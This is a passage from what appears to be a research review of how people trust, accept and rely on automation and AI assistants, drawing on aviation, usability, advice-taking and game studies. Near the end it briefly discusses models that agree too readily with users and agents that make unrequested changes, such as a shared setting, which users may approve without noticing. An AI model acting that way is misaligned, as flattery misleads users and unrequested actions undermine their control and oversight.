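Despite the low average, trust can determine whether people use a system. Hancock and colleagues describe an armed robot called SWORD that the US military sent to Iraq in 2007. Malfunctions had caused it to move unexpectedly. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because they did not trust it to behave safely.

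### Satisfaction and results in usability tests

Usability researchers have asked a similar question about software and other products. They measure satisfaction instead of trust, and they define "effectiveness" as how accurately and completely people finish tasks with a product. They rarely compare these results with how people do without the product, so their measure is closer to team performance.

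Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, asked researchers for the raw data from 386 studies and obtained usable data from 73. In the 39 studies that measured both effectiveness and satisfaction, the correlation averaged .16 and was positive in 86% of studies. Unreliable questionnaires could explain only a little of this weakness. If the satisfaction scores were as noisy as those from the average home-made questionnaire in the sample, correcting for that noise would raise the correlation only to about .19.

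People were not much better at judging their own results. In six studies that asked participants how well they had done, the average correlation between their answers and their measured performance was .22, which Hornbæk and Law could not distinguish from zero.

In *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, Sauro and Lewis (2009) responded with data from 90 industry usability tests. Satisfaction ratings given after each task had an average correlation of .51 with task completion, but for a single rating at the end of the test, the correlation was .24. A rating given right after a task can reflect what just happened, while a final rating has to cover all the tasks.

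Failure was also fairly easy to notice, because many of the tasks were chores such as submitting an expense report or checking the status of one. In nearly all the tests, one group of people used one product. The higher correlation therefore shows that people are less satisfied with tasks that go wrong, but it is weak evidence of whether they could pick the better of two products.

### What correlations of this size mean

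Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. The last column of the table shows how many of 100 cases in the top half on one measure would also be in the top half on the other, assuming that both measures follow a bell curve. A value of 50 would mean no relationship.

| Relationship | Correlation | Variation accounted for | Also in the top half, out of 100 |
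|---|---|---|---|
| Robot performance and trust (Hancock and colleagues) | .34 | 12% | 61 |
| Trust and dependence (Patton) | .15 | 2% | 55 |
| Effectiveness and satisfaction (Hornbæk and Law) | .16 | 3% | 55 |
| Task completion and satisfaction, rated after each task (Sauro and Lewis) | .51 | 26% | 67 |
| Task completion and satisfaction, rated once at the end (Sauro and Lewis) | .24 | 6% | 58 |

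Users in the more trusting half are therefore only slightly more likely than not to be in the half who use the system most. Robot performance has the strongest relationship with trust, but even there, about four in ten cases would combine above-median performance with below-median trust, or the reverse.

Weak correlations can still matter on average. In the studies where Hornbæk and Law could compare preferences with errors, the error rate was about 13% with preferred interfaces and 18% with the others. On those figures, a company that always chose the preferred interface would have over a quarter fewer errors across many products than one that always chose the other. It would still sometimes choose the worse interface, and it could not tell from the ratings alone when it had done so.

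### Improving one system and comparing two

An experimenter can test how reliability affects trust by changing how often a system is wrong while keeping its display and timing the same. If trust rises when errors fall, the lower error rate is the likely cause. Someone choosing between two finished assistants can't isolate accuracy in this way. One may be more accurate but also slower, blunter or less familiar in its methods, and users respond to all of these differences.

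The effects that Hancock and colleagues reported can illustrate how people might trust the less reliable of two robots more. Suppose robot X is more reliable than robot Y, but by only half the margin in those experiments. Its reliability then gives it an advantage in trust of about 0.36. Robot Y has the more appealing manner, which gives it an advantage of 0.47. If the two effects simply add together, people will trust Y slightly more, though making either robot more reliable would still increase trust in it. Across many pairs of robots, people would usually trust the more reliable one more, because manner would sometimes favour it and sometimes make no difference.

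Real effects may not simply add together, but judging by their sizes, an ordinary difference in manner could outweigh a modest difference in performance. In the flight simulator, people gave the same AI higher trust scores when its advice appeared only at certain moments, even though its skill had not changed.

Usability research suggests that people don't always prefer the interface they perform better with. Hornbæk and Law describe an earlier review of 57 studies by Nielsen and Levy, in which performance predicted which interface people preferred in about three-quarters of cases. An experiment in which people trust the less effective of two assistants is therefore not surprising by itself, and it does not contradict the finding that reliability raises trust.

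### People who use AI advice and language models

Users can base their trust on an assistant's performance only if they find out how it performed. Knowledge at Wharton describes two online experiments, with 800 and 711 participants, in which Hosanagar and colleagues asked people to predict whether speed daters would want to meet again. Participants made a prediction, saw an AI's prediction and could then revise their own. Telling them whether the AI had been right had a larger effect on how much they followed it than explaining how it worked.

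The researchers called this "behavioural trust", but they measured reliance, using the *weight of advice*. This is how far a person moves from their first answer, divided by the gap between that answer and the AI's. Someone who starts at 25%, sees the AI predict 50% and settles on 50% has a weight of 1. Some people went from 25% to 75% after seeing the same prediction, which gives a weight of 2 and makes little sense as a response to the advice. Feedback and explanations improved people's predictions modestly at most, so greater reliance did not bring an equal gain in performance.

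*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tracked doctors' trust in a simulated AI assistant as they diagnosed 30 cases. After each case, the doctors learned the correct diagnosis and then rated their trust. When the AI disagreed with their own diagnosis and was wrong, they switched to its answer 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When the AI was right, they rejected its answer 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

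These differences look larger than the average correlation of .15 between trust and dependence would suggest. Frequent ratings and immediate feedback may explain part of the gap, and doctors who trusted the AI more may also have differed from the others in skill. Either way, misuse was more common when trust was high, and disuse was more common when it was low.

Another recent experiment found no statistically significant correlation between students' accuracy and how much they said their trust had been damaged. In *User Perception of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning* (Srinivasaprasad, Kanbur and Duffy, 2026), 31 graduate students answered verbal reasoning questions with help from what appeared to be a chatbot. Researchers were sending prepared replies, which varied between short bullet points, long explanations, poorly organised lists and vague hints. Students who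 noticed more inconsistency reported more damage to their trust (rank correlation .62). But the reported damage had a correlation of only .13 with how many questions they answered correctly (p = 0.503).

Srinivasaprasad and colleagues' data do not establish their conclusion that trust can fall while an AI tool remains effective. The survey asked how much inconsistency had affected students' trust, not how much they trusted the chatbot overall. The correlation also compares different students, and a strong reader may score well whatever they think of the chatbot's help. With 31 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −.24 to .46, so the study cannot rule out a moderate positive relationship or a weaker negative one.

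*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) used a longer and more realistic task. Twenty professionals at a technology company had 30 minutes to build a model that predicted which employees would leave an organisation, using an AI agent that could write and run code. People who had reported more trust in AI beforehand were more confident in the result afterwards (a rank correlation of .68) and more satisfied with the AI (.53). Their trust did not correlate significantly with how complete or valid the work was.

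With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about .44 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a modest link between trust and the quality of the work. Everyone also used the same agent and stated their trust before starting, so the experiment tested whether people with more trust produce better work. It did not test whether improving the agent would raise trust.

Participants also saw a misleading sign of success. The data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute measure. Of the 15 people who trained a model, 11 made mistakes that gave it information it should not have had, usually by having it predict the substitute from the same data they had used to construct it. In the researchers' trial runs, this error produced about 90% accuracy, although the model had learned nothing meaningful about who would leave.

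## Assistants that contradict the user or take over the work

To improve people's decisions, an assistant must sometimes disagree with them, and to reduce their workload, it must do some of the work itself. Either can make people less willing to accept it. Someone who has already chosen a plan may think different advice is wrong even when it is right. Someone with a very capable partner may have less control over the task and contribute less to the result. Aviation researchers have found evidence of both effects, though neither appears every time. An experiment with AI partners in a game suggests that capable partners aren't necessarily unpopular.

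### When disagreement looks like error

Suppose a person chooses correctly between two options 80% of the time, and an assistant does so 95% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree in 23 of every 100 cases, with the assistant right in 19 and the person right in 4. A person who learns the correct answer after each choice will soon see that the assistant is better. Without that feedback, they can only check the advice against their own judgement.

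Someone who assumes they are always right will count all 23 disagreements as errors by the assistant and put its accuracy at 77%. They would put the accuracy of an assistant that always made the same choices as they did at 100%, even though it would be right 80% of the time and would never help them.

Few people are that sure of themselves, but milder overconfidence has a similar effect. If people believe that they are right with probability p and the assistant with probability q, then when the two disagree, they should think the assistant is right with probability

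q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)].

With the true figures, this comes to 83%. Someone who mistakenly believes that they are right 95% of the time and the assistant 80% of the time will get 17%. Given that false belief, it is reasonable to reject the advice. This could have happened in the balancing experiment, where participants disagreed most with the reinforcement-learning assistants and could not see who was right.

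### Controllers and their own solutions

Air traffic controllers can usually keep two aircraft apart in several acceptable ways, by turning either aircraft left or right or by changing its speed. Hilburn, Westin and Borst (2014), in *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?*, used this variety to study "strategic conformance", or how closely an aid's way of solving problems appears to match the user's. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, describes the experiment in detail.

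Sixteen experienced air traffic controllers first resolved conflicts between simulated aircraft by hand. Each conflict came up four times, but the researchers rotated the map and renamed the entry and exit points to disguise the repetition. Two weeks later, the controllers worked on the same conflicts with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half replayed a colleague's different but workable solution. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion. They said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

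Controllers accepted 75.0% of the suggestions that matched their own solutions and 56.6% of those that came from a colleague. They also agreed more with the matching suggestions and responded to them about a second faster. Every solution came from a controller in the same group, so the two kinds of advice were probably about equally good on average. The experiment therefore shows that controllers accept matching advice more often when quality is similar, but not that they would reject better advice that differed from their own. Westin measured acceptance and agreement, not trust.

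Traffic affected acceptance about as much as matching did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of suggestions in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. Matching also seemed to affect their agreement less in heavy traffic, though this result was not statistically significant (p = 0.095). Westin suggests that busy controllers did not fully evaluate the advice. If so, people are most likely to object to unfamiliar advice when they have time to compare it with their own plan.

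Controllers also rejected a quarter of their own earlier solutions. Westin, Borst and Hilburn looked for the reason in two smaller experiments with fourteen controllers, reported in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015). One possible reason was that people do not always solve the same problem in the same way. Ten of the fourteen were consistent across all four repetitions of a conflict, but they only had to meet one of four definitions of consistency. For example, a controller might always send one aircraft behind the other but vary which aircraft to turn. A replay could therefore match a controller's earlier solution but not the one they now had in mind. In that case, the original experiment may have underestimated the effect of a true match.

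The new experiments provided little support for the effect. Nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 matching suggestions and 12 of 18 that did not match, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, whether or not they matched. Some said they accepted advice they disagreed with, so acceptance in a simulator may partly reflect a willingness to go along with the exercise.

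The experienced controllers were also told that some of the advice came from a human controller and some from automation, although the solutions were the same. They rated the supposedly human advice as closer to what they would have done, by 19% on the rating scale. A sample of five is too small to settle the matter, but the result suggests that how well advice seems to match people's own approach depends partly on who they think gave it.

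### When optimised advice won

*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger experiment that used machine learning instead of replays. The researchers recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed data from 32. Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand and, several weeks later, received three kinds of advice. Personal advice was based on the controller's own habits, and group advice on the whole sample's. Optimised advice was designed to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible, regardless of what controllers preferred.

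| Experiment | Separation the optimised advice aimed for | Advice that controllers agreed with most |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, scenario A | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised |
| Italy, scenario B | 7.7 nautical miles | No overall difference |
| Sweden, scenario A | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised |
| Sweden, scenario B | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group |

The Italian result in scenario A may not contradict the earlier finding, even though controllers preferred advice that took no account of their habits. They also rated this optimised advice as the most similar to what they would have done. The personal advice rested on only six examples of each conflict, and most controllers had varied in how they handled them, so the software may have failed to capture what each controller wanted.

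In all three scenarios where agreement differed, controllers tended to agree most with the advice they rated as most like their own. They gave both ratings during the same pause, so a general liking for the advice could have influenced both. The researchers had measured the controllers' habits weeks before, so those habits provide a more independent check. Controllers who usually kept aircraft about as far apart as the optimised advice did tended to respond to it better, but only some of these comparisons were statistically significant, and one showed the opposite.

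Explaining the advice did not make controllers accept it more. If anything, they responded less favourably as the displays became more detailed. The most detailed display showed a diagram of the available headings and a sentence that included the intended separation between aircraft. Westin and colleagues suggest that the extra information made it easier for controllers to notice that the advice aimed for a different separation from the one they preferred.

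An aid that imitates its users could therefore gain acceptance without becoming any more useful. Westin warns that matching people's preferences can influence their trust regardless of how reliable the system is. The 2015 paper suggests a compromise: a new aid starts by imitating the controller and departs from those habits only as trust develops. The researchers did not test this. The aid would also copy controllers' mistakes at the start, when controllers are least familiar with it.

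### Pilots who prefer to give their consent

People can object to automation even when it does exactly what they would have done, because they wanted to do it themselves or at least decide when it happened. Aviation researchers distinguish two ways for pilots and automation to share control over when to act. Under *management by consent*, the automation proposes an action and waits for the pilot to approve it. Under *management by exception*, it acts unless the pilot stops it.

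In *Automation Management Strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred management by consent and most often gave control as the main reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when they were short of time, had a heavy workload or faced a less critical task. About 78% said that automation had surprised them.

Pilots have good reason to want control over systems that can surprise them, since they are responsible for the flight even when the design limits what they can do. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes the 1994 crash of an Airbus at Nagoya. The copilot had accidentally engaged a mode that set the autopilot to climb while the crew was still trying to land. The crew did not understand why the aircraft was resisting them and could not override the autopilot by pushing against it. The aircraft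 pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

Requiring consent does not ensure that pilots notice what they are consenting to. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. Each descent contained a problem that should have led the pilot to refuse or intervene. The pilots often missed it, especially under time pressure.

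*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), an earlier paper from the same research, explains the two types of problem. In a *goal conflict*, the instruction itself makes no sense, as when a pilot is cleared to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an *implementation conflict*, the automation carries out a sensible instruction in a way the pilot does not expect. Pilots were worse at noticing implementation conflicts and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

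Olson gives an example of automation doing too much. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions along the old route. That makes sense if the aircraft will now approach from the opposite direction, but not if it is only moving to a parallel runway. Pilots tend to check for the changes they expect, so they often overlook the deletion and may fail to meet an altitude restriction that controllers still require.

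More automation made some of these problems harder to handle. In a 1999 simulator study that Olson describes, some pilots had a system that loaded instructions from air traffic control straight into the flight computer. They no longer had to enter each instruction themselves, which removed an occasion to think about it. These pilots were less likely to notice when they were told to "descend" to an altitude above their own. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some investigated what they thought was an autopilot fault because they did not know their current altitude.

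Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots' low trust in automation contributed to poor detection, as did their high trust in air traffic control. Pilots who distrust a system may still not know what to look for.

These results make pilots' preference for management by consent weaker evidence that it works. They do not show that management by exception would have been safer, because pilots who missed a problem when asked for approval might also have missed it if the automation had acted without asking.

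### Recommendations and hints for diverting a flight

Advice can reduce a pilot's control even if the pilot makes the final decision. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) asked 32 professional pilots to choose where to land when they could not reach their destination. Every pilot had a tablet that listed nearby airports with their weather, runways and distance. Eight pilots had only this list, and eight also received recommended airports once an emergency began. Another eight received hints throughout the flight that highlighted each airport's possible drawbacks but never recommended an airport. The last eight received hints during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

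In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed an hour before the flight was due to land. The software recommended nearby Hanover but did not account for the many other flights that would also divert there. The researchers counted a pilot as over-relying on the software if the pilot chose Hanover without thinking about traffic.

| Help | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| List only | 1 of 8 |
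| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Recommendations significantly increased this error compared with the plain list (one-sided p = 0.02). Only two pilots in the recommendation group considered traffic, and both were among the three who ignored the recommendations and reasoned independently. But the study does not establish that hints are safer than recommendations, since 6 of 8 pilots made the error with recommendations and 4 of 8 with hints (two-sided p ≈ 0.61). Hints also misled some pilots, who found it hard to ignore red highlights for slightly wet runways that they considered safe.

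The software did save time in some situations. After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided about 85 to 119 seconds faster on average than those with the plain list, and nearly all the pilots in every group chose the same airport. When a passenger had a suspected heart attack, pilots given recommendations decided about 82 seconds faster if they had also had hints beforehand, though this result was only marginally significant (p = 0.073). Those pilots had often already worked out a plan, and the recommendation confirmed it.

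In interviews, seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Those who objected said recommendations took pilots out of the decision. All the pilots accepted the highlights, and one who had used the hints said, "I have the feeling that I'm using the system".

The pilots who worried about being left out of the decision had identified a real risk, given what happened at Hanover. Their dislike of being told what to do is not evidence here that users reject effective help. Zhang and colleagues did not collect trust ratings. Their study also cannot rank the four versions by overall effectiveness, because most diversions have no single correct answer.

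### Five partners in a game

The controllers and pilots in these studies could usually refuse what the automation proposed. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied AI partners that acted without asking. In the study's game, a person and an AI agent each steered a square around a circular arena to intercept moving targets worth up to 15 points. Both played for a high team score, but only one of them could catch each target. Markers showed which target each player was pursuing. Up to 5 targets were available at once in some rounds, and up to 15 in others.

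All five agents used the same planning program, which compared sequences of up to three targets, but they differed in how they took account of the person. The last two columns give the percentage of participants who preferred each agent, averaged over its pairings with the other four.

| Agent | What it did | Chosen, 5 targets | Chosen, 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Went for the best targets, whatever the person was doing | 20% | 23% |
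| Omit | Left alone any target the person was about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Same as Omit, but stayed in the half of the arena away from the person | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Same as Omit, but paused between targets for about as long as the person did | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Same as Omit, but went for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

The researchers analysed data from 287 people. Each played three-minute rounds with two of the agents, first at one target density and then at the other. After each pair of rounds, they rated both agents and chose which one they preferred to play with. The researchers varied the order and changed the agents' colours so people would not recognise them in the second half. Unlike participants in the balancing experiment, these people could directly compare two different kinds of agent.

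Ignorant scored more points itself than any other agent, but its human partners scored the fewest. With 5 targets, Ignorant's teams had the highest average score, closely followed by Omit's. With 15, Omit's teams were slightly ahead, though the difference was too small to rule out chance. Yet among people who had played with both, 82% preferred Omit with 5 targets and 71% with 15.

Designers of this game could therefore have both a good team score and a partner people liked. If two players chase the same target, one of them makes a wasted trip. Omit gave up some targets it could have reached, but its partner wasted less effort, and the two effects roughly balanced. In a task where a person's choices are usually poor, leaving those choices alone might lower the team's score much more.

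With 5 targets, people rated Ignorant about as competent as Divide and Delay but were far less willing to choose it, so perceived incompetence does not explain their reluctance. Many complained that it was a poor teammate. The experiment shows that people can dislike working in a successful team, but it doesn't show that they trust capable assistants less, because the questionnaire had no question about trust.

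### Unequal scores and stolen targets

Mayer and colleagues used a statistical model to find out what predicted people's choices. For any two agents X and Y, it took the form

log[P(choose X) / P(choose Y)] = β₀ + β₁(X₁ − Y₁) + β₂(X₂ − Y₂) + …

where X₁ and Y₁ might be the number of times each agent took a target the person was pursuing, and X₂ and Y₂ the gap between the person's and the agent's scores. Each β shows how much a difference on that measure changed people's preference, and β₀ allows for a preference for whichever agent they met first.

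The researchers judged each measure by its Bayes factor, which compares how well models with and without that measure fit the data. A value of 1 favours neither model, and values above 10 count as strong evidence for an effect. Unequal scores made people less likely to choose an agent, with Bayes factors of 7 for 5 targets and 272 for 15. People minded falling behind the AI more than being ahead of it. The Bayes factor for stolen targets was about 8,100 with 5 targets but 2.5 with 15, when people had plenty of others to pursue.

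Neither the person's score nor the agent's clearly predicted the choice. Mayer and colleagues conclude that performance did not drive preference, but the Bayes factors for the scores lay between about 0.8 and 1.4, which is close to no evidence either way. The researchers themselves count a value as evidence that a measure made no difference only if it is below one third. Their model also included both the two scores and the gap between them, which makes the effects hard to separate.

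A direct comparison casts doubt on the idea that people mainly wanted equal scores. The researchers designed Delay to behave like Omit, except that it slowed the agent to the person's pace to narrow the score gap. 77% of people preferred Omit to Delay with 5 targets, and 65% did with 15. However, only about 29 people compared each pair, and they may have disliked the pauses for another reason, such as the agent seeming sluggish.

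The evidence that people disliked interference is more consistent. Omit, Divide, Delay and Bottom-Feeder all left the person's targets alone, and between 71% and 86% of people preferred each of them to Ignorant at both densities.

How much people liked a partner that gave way to them depended on the number of targets. With 5 targets, Bottom-Feeder left the valuable ones to the person and collected the rest, and it was the favourite. With 15, people rated it the least competent of the five partners, and its popularity fell. Mayer and colleagues suggest that chasing low-value targets made sense when there were few to choose from but looked wasteful when better ones were available.

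People also tended to prefer agents whose playing style they thought was similar to their own, much as the controllers preferred familiar solutions. Together, people's ratings of the agents correctly predicted more than 80% of their choices, compared with 62% for scores, stolen targets and other recorded behaviour. However, people rated both agents side by side just before choosing between them, so the ratings may partly reflect a choice they had already made.

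An earlier experiment pointed to predictability instead. Mayer and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Siu and colleagues in which people playing Hanabi, a cooperative card game, preferred agents that followed fixed rules to agents that had learned to play. The rule-based agents were more predictable and easier to play with. Later research on cooperative agents added other qualities, including warmth and competence. In the target game, all five agents followed fixed rules, and people said they understood each agent's intentions about equally well. An agent can therefore be unpopular even if it follows fixed rules and isn't hard to understand.

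Participants received the same payment whatever they scored, and each round lasted only three minutes. More of them might have put up with Ignorant for a few extra points if money or safety had been at stake. They had also come to play a game, and an agent that took their targets left them much less to do.

### Assistants that answer and agents that act

A text assistant can contradict a user's plan only if the user has one. Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol usually has no answer in mind. A doctor who has already made a diagnosis, or a programmer who has settled on a design, has reason to see a different answer as an error. The controllers' results probably apply best to these experienced users, who may reject a good suggestion because it is not what they would have done. The results may also apply to amateurs with firm opinions, but none of the controller studies tested them.

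Unlike a controller with 15 seconds to respond, someone using a text assistant can ask for reasons, which could help if they can check them. But the controllers who saw more detailed explanations did not accept more of the advice, so people who want a different solution may still like an assistant less, even if it explains its advice. The same preference for familiar answers would raise the ratings of models that agree too readily, and ratings alone would not distinguish a model that found the right answer from one that repeated the user's.

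A text assistant is less likely to make users feel that it has taken over, because its answer has no effect until they use it. Many people also ask for help because they do not want to do the work themselves, just as the pilots were willing to give up control under a heavy workload. But a single confident recommendation can discourage people from thinking about what the assistant left out, as it did for the pilots who chose Hanover. A list of considerations might leave more of the judgement to users, but it would require more effort from them.

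An AI agent that edits files, sends messages or makes purchases can cause both problems. It may choose a method the user would not have chosen, and act before the user can object. The target game is a good model for an agent that edits a document while its user is working on the same page, but a poorer one for an agent that completes a task overnight, when the user and agent are not competing for the same work. Users are then more likely to object that the agent went beyond what they asked for.

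One remedy is for the agent to ask for approval before each step, and the pilots' survey suggests that many users would like this. The cockpit experiments suggest that approval would be least reliable when the agent does something the user had no reason to expect. A programmer who approves a change to one function may not notice that the agent has also altered a shared setting. Users might rate such an agent highly for keeping them in control while approving many of its mistakes. To test this, an experimenter would have to plant unrequested actions among the agent's proposals and count how many of them users refuse.

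## False alarms and errors the user can see

When a hazard is rare, even an accurate warning system gives mostly false warnings. Users then have good reason to doubt each warning, although the system may still prevent accidents. A designer can reduce false alarms by making the system less sensitive, but it will miss more real hazards. Users could therefore trust a more protective system less than a less protective one. How much this matters depends on whether users can check a warning for themselves and which of the system's errors they notice.

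### Why most warnings can be false

Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 landing approaches involves a real hazard. A warning system detects 99% of the hazards and gives a false alarm on 1% of the safe approaches. In 100,000 approaches there are 100 hazards, and the system warns of 99 of them. It also gives 999 false alarms on the other 99,900 approaches, so only about 9% of its warnings are real. The general formula for the share of real warnings is

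hp / [hp + f(1 − p)],

where p is how often the hazard occurs, h is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. If the hazard occurred on 1 in 10 approaches, about 92% of the same system's warnings would be real.

A pilot who flew 500 approaches a year would hear five or six warnings in that time, but only about one every two years would be real. The system's silence is far more dependable than its warnings, since only 1 in about 99,000 approaches without a warning involves a hazard. But nothing happens on those approaches to remind the pilot that the system is working.

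Most warning systems reduce their evidence to a single number, such as an estimated chance of a crash, and warn when that number passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed hazards. The table shows this tradeoff for the system above, assuming the evidence follows bell curves of equal width on safe and hazardous approaches.

| False-alarm rate | Hazards detected, out of 100 | False alarms in 100,000 approaches | Share of warnings that are real |
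|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.9 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 94 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 82 | 10 | 89% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% removes about 900 false alarms but adds about five missed hazards, or one for every 180 false alarms removed. If a miss can destroy the aircraft and a false alarm causes one abandoned landing, a designer could reasonably keep the 1% rate and accept that 91% of the warnings will be false.

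That reasoning assumes that pilots respond to both versions equally well. Suppose instead that they act on 60% of warnings when 9% are real, and on 95% when about half are. Although it detects more hazards, the more sensitive version would then prevent 59 of the 100 accidents, while the less sensitive one would prevent 89.

The crash predictor in the balancing experiment had a high threshold to limit false alarms. False alarms cannot easily explain why participants gave the reinforcement-learning assistants lower trust ratings, because the same rules determined when every assistant's arrows appeared.

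### Separating false alarms from misses

Researchers who study alarms distinguish *compliance* from *reliance*. Compliance is acting when a warning sounds. Reliance, a term they use more narrowly than other researchers do, is getting on with other work while the system is silent. A logical user would comply less with a system that gave many false alarms, but would still rely on its silence if it never missed anything.

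Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of its safe range on half of the 80 trials, and the student had to report this as quickly as possible. One group had no aid and another had a spoken alarm that was always right. The other two groups had alarms that were right on 60% of trials. In one of these groups, all the alarm's errors were false alarms, and in the other they were all misses. Students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

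The table shows how well each group did with the gauge. Sensitivity measures how well people told failures from normal readings, where 0 would mean guessing.

| Aid | Errors by the aid in 80 trials | Sensitivity | Average time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Always right | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 32 misses | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 32 false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |

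The false alarms did more damage than the misses. When the miss-prone aid sounded an alarm, students responded in 0.37 seconds on average, as fast as those with the perfect aid. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first. Even so, they wrongly reported a failure after 35% of the false alarms. Students with the miss-prone aid overlooked only 5% of the failures it missed.

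Even on trials with no alarm, students in the false-alarm group tracked the target less accurately than those with the perfect aid. Neither aid ever missed a failure, so silence was equally reliable for both groups. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the whole system as error-prone. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an earlier eye-tracking experiment by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, also found that frequent false alarms drew people's attention to the gauges and away from their other tasks.

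However, the false-alarm-prone aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials. Someone who expects an alarm nine times out of ten may glance at the gauge beforehand to judge the alarm sooner, so the glance need not reflect distrust. Each group also had only eight students, and failures were far more common than real hazards are in flight.

The experiment measured how students behaved and included no questions about trust. But if they distrusted the false-alarm-prone aid, they were right to, because they performed worse with it than the unaided group did. Low ratings for such an aid would not show that people reject effective help.

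### Trust after a visible error

Alarm designers can choose which errors their systems make by setting the threshold, but forecasts and advice are sometimes wrong whatever the threshold. People who see these errors may give up on a system that is still better than they are. Dzindolet and colleagues found this in three experiments reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain. The students at first considered the automated aid trustworthy, but after seeing its errors they distrusted even reliable aids. Telling them why the aid might make mistakes restored some of their trust and made them rely on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

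In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied how people choose between a person's forecasts and a statistical model's. In three of the five experiments, the task was to predict how well business students had done. In the other two, it was to rank American states by number of departing airline passengers. Most participants first made practice forecasts, saw the model's forecasts, or both, and learned the right answer each time. They then chose whether a human's forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus.

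The model was more accurate than people in every experiment. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger for the business students and nearly twice as large for the airline rankings. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. *Reproducing the original findings* recalculated the figures below from the largest experiment's original data.

| Forecasts seen during practice | Chose the model |
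|---|---|
| None | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Participants in this experiment held mistakes against the model more than against people. After seeing the model's forecasts, they rated their confidence in it about 0.3 points lower on a five-point scale. Seeing their own forecasts, which were much worse, did not significantly change their confidence in themselves. Pride alone does not explain this pattern, because it also appeared when participants chose between the model and another person.

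Participants who had seen both sets of forecasts still had more confidence in the model than in themselves (3.36 versus 2.90). But 58% of them bet on themselves, so their choices again did not match their stated trust.

These experiments show that people can start using a good system less after they see it make errors. Dietvorst and colleagues never asked anyone to choose between a better and a worse model, so the results do not show that people prefer a system that makes more errors. A model with fewer errors would also give people fewer reasons to abandon it. People are most likely to misjudge a system when they have seen its errors and compare it with an alternative whose errors they have not seen or are inclined to forgive.

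Later results are mixed. In *Watch Me Improve* (2021), people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they did not know. They relied on the two differently only after seeing them make errors, and this difference disappeared if the adviser also showed that it could learn.

Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, found no such difference straight after an error. Participants forecast river levels and decided how high to stack sandbags. The first piece of advice they received was badly wrong and the next nine were good. Half believed the advice came from an algorithm and half believed it came from an expert, but the numbers were identical. Use of the algorithm's advice did not fall further than use of the expert's after the error, and it increased more over the following rounds. With 87 people in the analysis, the experiment could have missed a small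 initial difference. But the recovery suggests that measuring a single choice soon after an error may exaggerate how long the aversion lasts.

How obvious the error is may also explain some of the disagreement. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments on errors that even people with little expertise confidently recognise. These errors put people off more than equally large errors that were harder to spot, both for a model that estimated quantities and for a language model that answered reasoning questions. People avoided human advisers in much the same way after a blatant mistake. If that is right, whether people can see an error often matters more than whether a machine or a human made it.

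### Warnings in air traffic control

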